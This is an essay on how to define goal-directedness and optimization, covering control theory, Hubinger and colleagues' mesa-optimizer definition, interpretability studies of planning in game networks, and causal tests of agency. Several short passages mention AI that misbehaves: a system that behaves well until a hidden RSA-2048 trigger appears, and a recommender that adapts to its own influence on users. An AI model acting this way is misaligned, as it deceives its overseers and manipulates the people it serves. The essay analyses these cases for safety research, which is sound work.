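The philosopher Andrew Woodfield attacked Nagel on the fourth reading in 1976, and the fifth is Nagel's reply. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a pair of arms that spin with a steam engine and spread as it speeds up, which reduces the steam. If we unhitch the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The match between them comes from how somebody connected the parts, and no law of nature guarantees it. Bedau answers that the marble can be treated the same way. If we shatter the bowl, the restoring force no longer matches the disturbance, so that match also came from the structure of the system.

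The two cases aren't quite parallel, because an unhitched governor still has arms that could measure speed, and the engine still has a valve that could reduce the steam. A shattered bowl leaves nothing that could push the marble back. A ball on a spring is a better match for the governor. If we unhook the spring, its length no longer depends on the ball's position, but both are still intact. Few people would call a ball on a spring more goal-directed than a ball in a bowl.

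Bedau himself argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the centre doesn't benefit anything. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before but would be part of a goal-directed system, because the animal needs its balance. Bedau offers benefit as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. It doesn't exclude the bottle cap, which is useful to anyone carrying water.

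Larry Wright, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), also gave up on independent variables. He held that behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to bring about the goal and happens because it tends to do so. By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin is not goal-directed, because the slope pushes it whatever is at the bottom. That seems right, but Wright's "because" still has to be explained. Suppes reports that Wright's account of biological functions relied on an analogy with conscious selection, and that Nagel objected that natural selection has no conscious agent.

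### A constant push

William Powers's perceptual control theory (Powers 1994, *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*) treats organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that "control their perceptual inputs" (Yin, *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*). The theory distinguishes control from equilibrium. The ball's return is only equilibrium, because whoever pushes the ball up the slope also supplies the energy that brings it back down, whereas a control system resists the push with energy from its own supply.

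A steady push shows the difference. Suppose the basin has a stiffness of 2 N/m, so it pushes the ball back with 2 newtons for every metre the ball is from the centre. A constant force of 1 N moves the ball out to 0.5 m, where the basin also pushes with 1 N, and the ball stays there as long as the push lasts. The push has done 0.5 joules of work, half lost to friction and half stored by raising the ball. When the push stops, the stored 0.25 joules roll the ball back.

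Now add a motor that measures the ball's position and pushes it back with 18 N for every metre. *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) describes such a loop with four equations:

p = Ki × Qi

e = r − p

Qo = Ko × e

Qi = Kf × Qo + Kd × D

Qi is the quantity to be controlled, here the ball's distance from the centre. The sensor turns it into a perception, p, and subtracting p from the reference value r gives the error, e. The output Qo is the motor's force, D is the disturbance, and each K is a constant that converts one quantity into another. In our case the sensor is accurate (Ki = 1), the reference is the centre (r = 0) and Ko is 18. A force of 1 N from either source would move the ball 0.5 m against the basin, so Kf and Kd are both 0.5. With a push of 1 N, the equations give

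Qi = 0.5 × (−18 × Qi) + 0.5

so Qi is 0.05 m. The motor resists 0.9 N of the push and the basin resists the other 0.1 N.

The motor can't remove the last 5 centimetres of error, because it responds only to the current error and would stop pushing if there were none. A controller that also responds to the accumulated error can remove it. Suppose the motor's force also grows by 20 N per second for every metre of error. If the ball responds quickly, the error shrinks to about 1.8 centimetres after one second and 0.25 centimetres after three. Eventually the ball rests at the centre while the motor counters the full 1 N force.

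| System | Distance from the centre under 1 N | Same, with the motor's battery disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Basin, 2 N/m | 0.5 m | (no battery) |
| Basin with proportional motor | 0.05 m | 0.5 m |
| Basin with accumulating motor | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Stiffer basin, 20 N/m | 0.05 m | (no battery) |

### The motor and the stiffer basin

The last row of the table raises a serious objection to any definition based only on motion. The basin and proportional motor together push back with 20 N per metre, as does a basin ten times as stiff as the first. Forces determine motion, so two equal balls will move identically in the two systems under every push, as long as the motor reacts instantly and is strong enough. The work done on the ball is also the same. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study an object only through its inputs and outputs, without regard to its structure, but no such method can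 distinguish these two systems unless it treats the battery as an input.

Real motors are slower than this, and their delays sometimes distinguish them from passive structures. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots, corrects too hard and swings wider each time until it misses its target. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A ball in a still basin can't swing wider each time, because that takes energy that a passive structure doesn't have.

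Even when the accumulating motor works perfectly, the ball's motion shows that the motor has its own energy supply. The ball starts at the centre and ends there with the push still on, so the push has done no work overall. Friction has still turned some energy into heat, and that energy must have come from another supply. When the push stops, the motor is still applying 1 N, so the ball jumps about 5 centimetres to the other side before it settles. Motion can therefore sometimes prove that a system has its own energy supply, but it can't prove that a system has none, because the proportional motor leaves no such evidence.

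So we have to look inside for a part that registers the error and determines how much energy goes into the correction. The motor has such a part. A battery is neither necessary nor sufficient for a controller. The gull shows that a controller can run on outside energy. Bedau mentions a pendulum above an electromagnet. If the magnet has a steady current, it needs a power supply but doesn't respond to the position of the bob.

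We can test for such a part by interfering with it. If we shift the motor's sensor so that it reads 10 centimetres too high, the ball settles 9 centimetres from the centre. The stiffer basin and the bottle cap have no reading to falsify. The float valve in a toilet tank does, although it has no electronics and runs on mains pressure. Bending the float's arm makes the tank fill to a different level.

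A feedback definition based on this test excludes the passive cases we started with, such as the valley and the dam, and includes toilet tanks and thermostats, regardless of how any of them came about. It also excludes Wentworth's one-step solver, which would probably bother someone looking for dangerous software more than the inclusion of the toilet tank.

### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock reject the underlying assumption that goal-directedness comes from inside the object. Their paper *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024) explains persistence and plasticity by a large field that surrounds the object. A homing torpedo moves through the sound of its target ship, and wherever the torpedo starts or strays, that sound can direct it back. A dung beetle uses the light of the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the dung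 pile in a straight line.

In *Elusive but everywhere*, McShea and Babcock argue against the cyberneticists that a torpedo's feedback mechanism has no information about where the ship is, and that only the sound does. This is true of a torpedo on a shelf, but once the torpedo is in the water, its sensor picks up that information. If we cut the sensor's cable, the sound stays the same and the torpedo runs straight past the ship. McShea and Babcock accept that mechanisms are a critical part of the causal chain, but say that mechanisms "respond and execute" while fields guide.

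The field account covers falling rocks, since gravity surrounds a rock and guides it downwards. McShea and Babcock call a falling rock goal-directed, though only "minimally, negligibly", and acknowledge that most of their colleagues would find it outrageous to call it goal-directed at all. They regard goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with human intentions among the most complex cases, and they welcome a result that brings biology closer to physics. The ball in the valley is presumably also goal-directed on their account.

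By contrast, *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* gives a thrown ball as an example of an object without persistence, because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind deflects it. But gravity guides the ball just as it guides the rock. The two classifications are consistent only if the goal is the path for the ball and the ground for the rock, and the ball also reaches the ground whatever the wind does. So the field account needs a way to choose the goal before we can use it to judge whether an object is persistent.

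McShea's account in *Teleology* seems to exclude the bottle cap. It requires a balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, since an object that never strays has nothing to recover from, and a cap has no freedom to wander while it is screwed on tight. Moving a helium balloon 3 centimetres to the left moves its atoms 3 centimetres to the left on average, but McShea doesn't want to call a helium atom goal-directed. The water in a capped bottle is in much the same position as the helium.

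The biologist Ernst Mayr had drawn a sharper line between things like falling rocks and cooling iron, which merely follow natural laws, and organisms, whose growth and behaviour are controlled by a built-in program. Nagel replied that a program isn't sufficient, because one also controls the knee-jerk reflex, which doesn't persist towards a goal. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, think that Mayr didn't need the program. For them, what matters is that a goal-directed thing could fail, as most acorns fail to become oaks, and this is possible even if natural laws determine everything that happens. A ball rolling into a basin can also fail, by getting stuck behind a stone.

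The field account gives little reason to treat the motor and the stiffer basin differently, because both return the ball from the same places. Internal organization becomes important when the question is about agents. *Agency as internal control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) treats every agent as goal-directed, but counts a goal-directed thing as an agent only if the right internal hierarchy gives it some degree of control. This resembles Dovetail's distinction between boring optimizers and agents. The requirement that cyberneticists placed on goals now applies to agency instead, and the right kind of internal organization still has to be specified.

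In their recent *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, and ground them in the way the organism maintains itself. The bottom of the valley would not be a goal on this account, because rolling there does nothing to maintain the ball. But the homing torpedo, the cyberneticists' model of a purposeful machine, would not have a goal either, because it blows itself up when it reaches its target.

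## Requiring a search inside the object

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A route planner qualifies because it contains a measure of distance and compares routes by it. The procedure that trains a neural network also qualifies. A toilet tank does not, because it corrects its water level without comparing alternatives.

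### Optimized and optimizing

The ball, the cap and the rock on the beach all fail this test because none of them contains a set of options to compare. Showing this does not require choosing a baseline or measuring a basin.

Hubinger and colleagues, like Filan, say that the optimizer was the bottle cap's designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Suppose, for illustration, that the designer tested 1,000 lids and kept the one that leaked least. Compared with picking a lid at random, this choice scores about 10 bits, which measure the designer's search through the 1,000 lids.

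A neural network that classifies images is a similar case. Training searches for parameters that produce few errors, but the finished network generally turns an image into a label without searching. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore say that the network has a purpose but no goal.

| Object | Does it search? | Did a search produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No |
| Rock that blocks a pipe | No | No |
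| Valley with a lake | No | No |
| Dam | No | Yes, the engineers' |
| Bottle cap | No | Yes, the designer's |
| Image classifier | Generally not | Yes, the training procedure's |
| Liver | No | Only if natural selection counts as a search |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, the training procedure's |

The right-hand column separates the dam from the valley, which neither Yudkowsky's measure nor Flint's could do.

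The essay *Optimisation* gives practical reasons for distinguishing things that achieve an outcome very well because predictions guide them from things that do so because selection shaped them. People who overlook selection underrate how much work went into a thing, because they can't see any computation in it. They may also expect it to cope with new circumstances, which selected things tend to do badly. A bottle cap is useless on a jar of the wrong size, but its designer could make another cap that fits.

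### The case for looking inside

In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger defended the definition with another version of the red-door maze, in which a green arrow marks the end. A network that heads for the end and a network that heads for the arrow behave identically in training. So, perhaps, does a network that has no goal, only habits that work in the training mazes. The networks differ only in their internals, which determine what each one does when the arrow is no longer at the end.

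Hubinger also wants to predict which kind of network training will produce. Training tends to favour some internal structures, such as simpler ones, so we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside before we can estimate how often training will produce one. Hubinger expects training to favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. Dennett's approach is much harder to use for this estimate, because a system whose behaviour is best predicted by a goal could have almost any internal structure.

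More testing doesn't solve the problem. In an example that Hubinger credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Testers can't produce the factors, so they can't trigger the change, but the system could easily check the factors if somebody published them. This is a strong reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't show that we should look for a search, because a fixed rule such as "if these two numbers multiply to that one, do something else" would pass the same tests.

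Filan has a similar outlook. In a later review of the post on bottle caps, he described its worldview as the idea that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the definition he wanted, one that could be checked without running the system.

Ngo, who raised the black hole as a counterexample to Flint's definition, proposed defining optimization by computation. That would exclude the black hole, unless we say that every physical process computes its own next state. But a pocket calculator also computes, so the proposal needs to specify which computations count, and one answer is search.

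We can misread a mechanism even when we have access to it, for example by relying on misleading labels. Filan described to Hubinger a badly written maze program whose variable "my_utility" contains the length of the path and whose function "my_maximizer" actually finds the minimum, so the program takes the shortest route. Hubinger agreed that its real objective is the opposite of the one its labels suggest.

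### Plants, tables and natural selection

Hubinger and colleagues don't count plants as optimizers, because in their view plants follow heuristics that evolution selected and aren't trying to achieve anything. They do count humans, whose brains also run goal-directed algorithms. But people do many things without searching. Filan, interviewing Hubinger, gave the examples of jumping at a loud noise and conducting the interview because it was in the calendar. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, and that a person might search now and then for better habits and otherwise follow the ones they have.

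If a person following last month's plan still counts as an optimizer, a lookup table is harder to dismiss. One program for noughts and crosses finds its move by trying every continuation and comparing the results. Another looks up its move in a table of a few thousand answers generated by the first program. The person can search again and the table can't, but the two programs play identically because the table covers every position the game allows. We therefore can't tell them apart by their behaviour in new situations.

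They do differ if the rules change. If three in a row now loses, the searching program needs a change to one line, while the table needs new answers throughout. This is Flint's retargetability again, and a search that uses a separate objective is a good way to get it. Excluding the table therefore seems reasonable if we are worried about a capable system with a slightly wrong goal. A complete table for chess would be impossibly large, so a network trained on chess has to do something else in positions it has never met. The definition should help us find out whether it falls back on habits or on a search.

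Excluding Wentworth's one-step solver is harder to justify. It contains an explicit objective, but it produces only one candidate, so on a literal reading it doesn't search. We could widen "search" to include any method that reliably returns the best option, but the lookup table would then qualify too.

Natural selection has the reverse problem, because it tries out enormous numbers of candidates but has no explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer, though they call their comparison with machine learning only an evocative analogy. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that it doesn't meet their definition, since nothing in nature contains a representation of fitness, which would mean that no optimizer in their sense produced the liver. The essay adds that evolution can cycle, as it does with the throat colours of side-blotched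 lizards, so it can't be climbing towards a fixed objective.

A commenter compared the lizards with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent and the best way to play both change at every step, yet its training is plainly optimization. The essay's author became much less confident in the argument, but still thought that the requirement of an explicit representation needed changing.

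The same commenter showed that this requirement also excludes ordinary software. One line of code estimates 1/√x by repeating a single step:

new y = y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.3, the next estimates are 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. The code is minimizing the difference between x and 1/y², but it never writes down or calculates that difference. Filan called gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because each step visibly improves its objective a little, which is also true of this line of code once the estimate is close to the answer.

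The commenter guessed that Hubinger and colleagues required an explicit objective to exclude trivial objectives, which even a rock satisfies. A looser rule would accept any objective we can work out fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating the whole run and fitting an objective to the result.

The looser rule may count the ball as an optimizer. Suppose an engineer mills a metal sheet so that its height at each point x is proportional to (x² − 2)², covers it with thick oil and releases a marble. From anywhere between 0.1 and 2, the marble sinks to about 1.414, the square root of 2. We can read the objective off the shape of the sheet without watching the marble. The slope pushes the marble, which doesn't compare positions, but gradient descent doesn't have to compare them either, because each step can rely on just the slope at the current estimate. In the discussion under *Optimisation*,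 one reader doubted that gradient descent is a selective process, for the similar reason that it has no pool of candidates. Another answered that it selects among possible small steps by how much each would help. The same could be said of the sheet and the marble. The definition clearly excludes the ball only if we read it strictly, and the strict reading also excludes natural selection and the line of code.

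### Searching and steering

Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that people use "optimizer" for two clusters of processes, selection and control. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tries out many settings for a neural network, can produce any option in its search space and get feedback on how good that option is. Only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes exactly one path through the world, and each decision matters and changes which options remain.

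Yudkowsky's measure works better for a selection process, where the options and the objective are given and we can compare the result with a randomly chosen option. The missile never tries the other paths, so to score it we have to imagine them, choose a baseline, and perhaps infer what the missile is for.

Demski thinks that Hubinger and colleagues restricted optimization to selection, and that this choice isn't obviously right. *Selection vs Control* runs through a series of controllers:

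- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. It may do its job very well, but in a very predictable way.
- A thermostat senses and corrects.
- A plant resembles a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated goals in complicated environments, though no part of it seems to represent a target.
- A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is going, but probably steers by formulas and not by search.
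- A chess program has to make every move count, so it is a controller, and it chooses each move by searching.

Only the chess program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Things seem to Demski to become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series. A learned controller without any internal search might still push powerfully towards something nobody wanted. It could be badly misaligned, although it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance. Demski also suggests that somebody could invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps would score very low and thermostats high.

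A commenter on Filan's post had already proposed a structural test that would suit controllers. It requires an optimizer to have some awareness of a system's state, at least two options that affect that state, and a connection between the two that tends to increase an objective. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and has only one option. Filan's liver senses his blood but not his bank account, so it can't be optimizing his income. The answer for bubbles in boiling water is unclear because it depends on whether a bubble has the "option" of moving elsewhere, and the commenter accepted this ambiguity.

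Demski was still unsure what the distinction between selection and control amounts to. Evolution is clearly a selection process, but it runs live, like a controller. Selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. We can judge a chess program as a selection process, by how well it finds high-scoring moves within its own model of the game, or as a controller, by how well it plays against a human opponent.

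### Finding a search in a trained network

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that most trained networks of the time didn't search. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger thought it was probably relying mostly on a large collection of heuristics. Nobody could inspect the networks to check. Since then, researchers have found planning in at least some game-playing networks.

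The Sokoban network is the clearest case. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers guessed that a plan would record, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They trained simple classifiers on 3,000 games to read these directions from the network's activations. They also built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long path to its target. The network took the short path by default, and the researchers altered its activations to represent the long one.

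| Altered plan | Success, depending on the layer | Success with random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This shows that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists mostly of examples in which the network planned a simple route, then replaced it when the route turned out to be blocked.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the pruning of blocked paths and the choice between competing paths to particular connections in the network. When they removed the connections through which two competing paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

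They also used what they had learned to change what the network does in an unfamiliar situation. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence for Hubinger's claim that knowing the structure helps with new situations. However, the network's objective is only partly explicit, because its preference for short paths isn't part of the values it assigns to them. Even the best example therefore doesn't quite fit a strict reading of the definition.

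The evidence from chess is less encouraging. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. An earlier study found that the network alone looks ahead, representing future moves and using them to choose the current one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the winning move was the network's choice at an intermediate layer but not at a later one.

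They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and 87% involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quieter move. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A single connection carries information from the square of the player's next move but one back to the square of the current move. In 62% of the puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 others in the same part of the network.

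Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The training objective would have put 93% of its weight on the right move, so it didn't cause the failures. Anyone who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the network's moves would have mispredicted thousands of positions. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that they didn't know whether search was necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

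Looking ahead along one line of play isn't a search, since nothing is compared. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network looks ahead along more than one line. In 609 puzzles with alternative continuations, interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. The network also held some information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. One component mattered most when the opponent would immediately capture the piece that had just moved. In two other types of position, no single component of that kind mattered much, so a check for that component alone would have missed the look-ahead.

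These studies meet part of Filan's wish. Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the path-building mechanism from the network's weights, which is close to checking the source code. But they first had to find the channels that held the plan by inspecting them while the network played, and 21 channels still had no clear meaning. The other Sokoban study started from a guess about what a plan would contain, and such a guess is much easier to make for a puzzle of squares and boxes than for a system that answers questions or runs a company's software. It also required thousands of games. Running a Sokoban player is harmless, but Filan wanted to avoid running systems that might be harmful.

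Much larger systems are a long way from this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for crucial kinds of failure. Engineers who look for a search in such a system and find nothing can't yet conclude that it doesn't have one.

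## Asking whether the object would change if its effects changed

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes) if its actions had different effects on the world. Applying this test doesn't require recognizing a search, or any other mechanism, inside the system. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

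The paper uses a rock in a pipe as an example of something that isn't an agent. Suppose the rock and the pipe are both 5 centimetres across, so the rock stops the water completely. If we widen the pipe to 8 centimetres, the rock stays the same size and the water runs past it. A plumber who wanted to stop the water and knew about the new pipe would pick a bigger plug. In the narrow pipe, the rock and the plumber's plug both stop the water, so we can only see the difference by considering what would happen in another pipe.

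### A mouse on ice

The formal version of the test uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

A mouse that goes right finds the cheese 70% of the time, either by landing on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). A mouse that goes left finds it the other 30% of the time. If we change q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap and going left becomes the better choice. Going left also becomes better if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side.

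| p | q | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The ordinary variables in this example are which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each takes a new value on every trip. Each also has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that produces it. The mouse's decision rule produces its choice, p produces its position, and q determines whether it gets the cheese.

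1. Pick two mechanisms, such as q and the decision rule, and hold all the others fixed.
2. Change q and keep it changed for many trips, so that the mouse has a chance to find out.
3. Once the mouse has settled into a habit, record its decision rule.
4. If the rule is different from before, draw an arrow from q to the decision rule.
5. Repeat this for every pair of mechanisms.

Arrows run from q and p to the mouse's decision rule, but none runs to p, because the ice is just as slippery wherever the cheese is. Most of nature is like the ice in this respect. For example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one.

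The change in q has to last. If we move the cheese for a single trip, after the mouse has learned where the cheese usually is, the mouse can't know it has moved and goes right as before.

Two more checks show why the mouse responds. If a machine carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese should stop affecting its choice, because the choice no longer makes a difference. If the mouse still changed its habits, it would be responding to something other than their consequences. To find out whether the mouse wants the position or the cheese, we can hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing. It should then stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to the cheese.

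Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally and never switch between equally good rules without a reason, neither of which is true of real mice.

### A wider neck

Suppose a drinks company widens its bottle necks from 28 to 38 millimetres. The old cap is still 28 millimetres across, so it can't seal the new bottles. Like the rock, it isn't an agent, because it doesn't change when its effects do.

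A bottle cap responds a little to the neck, since its plastic stretches to fit one that is a fraction of a millimetre too wide. But it would stretch just as much if a foil seal underneath were already keeping the water in, so the stretching isn't a response to the cap's effect on the water. The check with the random machine excludes this kind of response.

The factory passes the test because it changes its moulds once it learns about the new neck. The remaining checks can show what the factory is adapting for, which may not be keeping the water in. If customers bought leaky bottles as readily as dry ones, the factory would probably stop changing its moulds to fit the neck. In that case keeping the water in is only a means, like the mouse's position, and the goal is sales. This differs slightly from saying that the designer searched for a lid that holds water, though both may be true of different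 people in the company.

### The ball depends on the labels

The ball in the valley is harder to classify. Suppose we release it many times and record where it stops and how high that spot is. If we then dig out the valley so that its lowest point is a metre further left, the ball stops a metre further left. If we flatten the ground, so that the ball's position makes no difference to its height, the ball no longer heads anywhere in particular. A mouse that wanted to be as low as possible would respond the same way, so under this procedure the ball's resting place counts as a decision and its height as the goal.

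This happens because we treated the shape of the valley as a mechanism, the rule that connects the ball's position to its height. If we instead treat the shape as an ordinary variable that acts on the ball, as the smell of cheese might act on the mouse, the ball's rule is "roll down whatever slope is here". That rule is the same in every valley, so in this model the ball isn't an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues criticize the method because the modeller has to label the variables by hand, and because it gives only a yes-or-no answer. Two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had worked on the method. Kenton and colleagues' proof avoids false results like the ball's by assuming that only decisions respond to their consequences in this way. But applying that assumption to the ball requires already knowing that the ball makes no decisions.

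If we reshape the valley for just one release, the ball responds at once, before it could have learned anything, whereas the mouse responds to a hidden change only after repeated experience. This suggests that the valley's shape is something the ball reacts to, not a consequence it has adapted to, so the labelling that excludes the ball is the better one.

### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooling unit. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps it on. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to a change in how its switch affects the temperature. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent.

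However, if the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Feedback definitions count the thermostat on its own, so the two approaches classify one of the standard examples differently.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is usually frozen, meaning it no longer learns, so it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The frozen policy alone is therefore generally not an agent. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple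 agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

One proposal for making content recommendations safer is to score the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, based on the user's original opinions. The system then seems to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions, because the score doesn't depend on their later opinions. But if engineers trained the model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, which would change the score and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, and a diagram that leaves out how the model was created wouldn't show this.

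### Three dams

Suppose three dams have each raised a stream from 30 centimetres deep to a metre. A landslide made one, beavers another and engineers the third. The earlier measures that consider only the water give all three the same score. Now suppose the ground beside each dam becomes porous, so that a dam of the old design would hold back only 40 centimetres of water.

None of the finished dams adapts. The landslide dam had no maker, and the hillside would have slid down anyway. Engineers who knew about the porous ground would have built a longer dam or chosen another site, but the beavers' case is harder to judge.

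According to the review *Beaver*, beavers prefer deep, slow water, where they feel safe from predators, and mostly dam small streams, where the water is often too shallow for them to feel safe (normally less than 70 centimetres). So they may be adapting their dams to the depth of the water, or they may be following a simpler rule that usually produces deep water.

The best-known evidence that beavers follow a simple rule when building dams comes from the mammalogist Lars Wilsson. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* describes how Wilsson raised young beavers away from their parents and put them in running water, where they built dams using their parents' techniques. In still or silently flowing water, beavers dug burrows and built nothing. But when Wilsson played them the sound of water running over rocks, they started to build, always on top of the loudspeaker. They did this even when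 there was no water, according to Britannica (2024).

A dam makes a stream both deeper and quieter, so watching a wild beaver can't show which effect matters. Building on top of the loudspeaker doesn't deepen any water, but the beavers did it anyway. If the building has a goal in this experiment, it is more likely to be reducing noise than deepening water.

Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, experimented with one young beaver. It didn't respond systematically to the water level. It went to great lengths to avoid flowing water, but when Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, points out that this beaver fled to a safer den when it heard the sounds and never built anything. So although the experiment seems to confirm Wilsson's result, it is evidence about what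 frightens a beaver rather than why beavers build dams.

Żurowski spent years observing beavers reintroduced to two lake districts in Poland. They built 27 dams at 17 sites, and at 16 of these the water flowed too slowly for a person to hear. Żurowski never found a dam on one river where water splashed noisily over branches in many places. The river was more than a metre deep and had plenty of winter food on its banks, so a dam would have been of little use. On a forest brook, beavers that had used up the food around their pond built another dam a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pool gave them safe access to more trees.

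Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and that they may use the sound of water to detect damage to a dam. This evidence is observational, and beavers may hear water that people can't, but it counts against the idea that the sound of running water is enough to make a beaver build. *Environmental cues influence timing and location of construction activity* notes that this idea rests mainly on studies of captive animals. In its drone surveys of 20 colonies in Montana, beavers began clearing trails, a stage before dam building, within a narrow range of stream flows.

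The loudspeaker doesn't settle the question, because it misinforms the beaver. A person who hears a recording of a running tap will go to the bathroom to turn it off, but that doesn't show the person is indifferent to water. The person would stop going after a few false alarms. An experiment that fits the definition would change what a dam does to the water and give the beavers enough time to find out.

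| Dam | Would the dam adapt? | Would its maker have adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide | No | It has no maker |
| Beavers' dam | No | Partly, though how far is uncertain |
| Engineers' dam | No | Yes |

If the beavers follow an inborn rule, they are in the same position as the thermostat. The rule would fail where running water was silent, but natural selection would presumably change it over many generations.

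### How far back the creation process runs

The creation process of a bottle cap could be the moulding machine, the factory, the engineer who drew the cap, or the natural selection that produced engineers. The machine alone fails the test, because it makes 28-millimetre caps until somebody changes the mould. Going back to natural selection makes the test too broad. A liver with its creation process would also count as an agent, because livers would have evolved differently if our food had contained different poisons.

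We could stop at the smallest system that would have adapted if the object's effects had changed. For the cap, that is the factory with its engineers, so we don't need to go back to evolution. For the liver, we probably have to go back to natural selection. For the rock or the landslide, we never find such a system. Kenton and colleagues let the answer depend on which variables the modeller includes, rather than giving a rule like this.

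Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer as an example. If the model contains the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, then the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer. If we leave out correctness instead, the designer's goal is just to produce that thermometer. They find all three descriptions reasonable. Abel and colleagues go further, concluding from this dependence on the choice of variables that one plausible choice can reveal an agent where another shows none.

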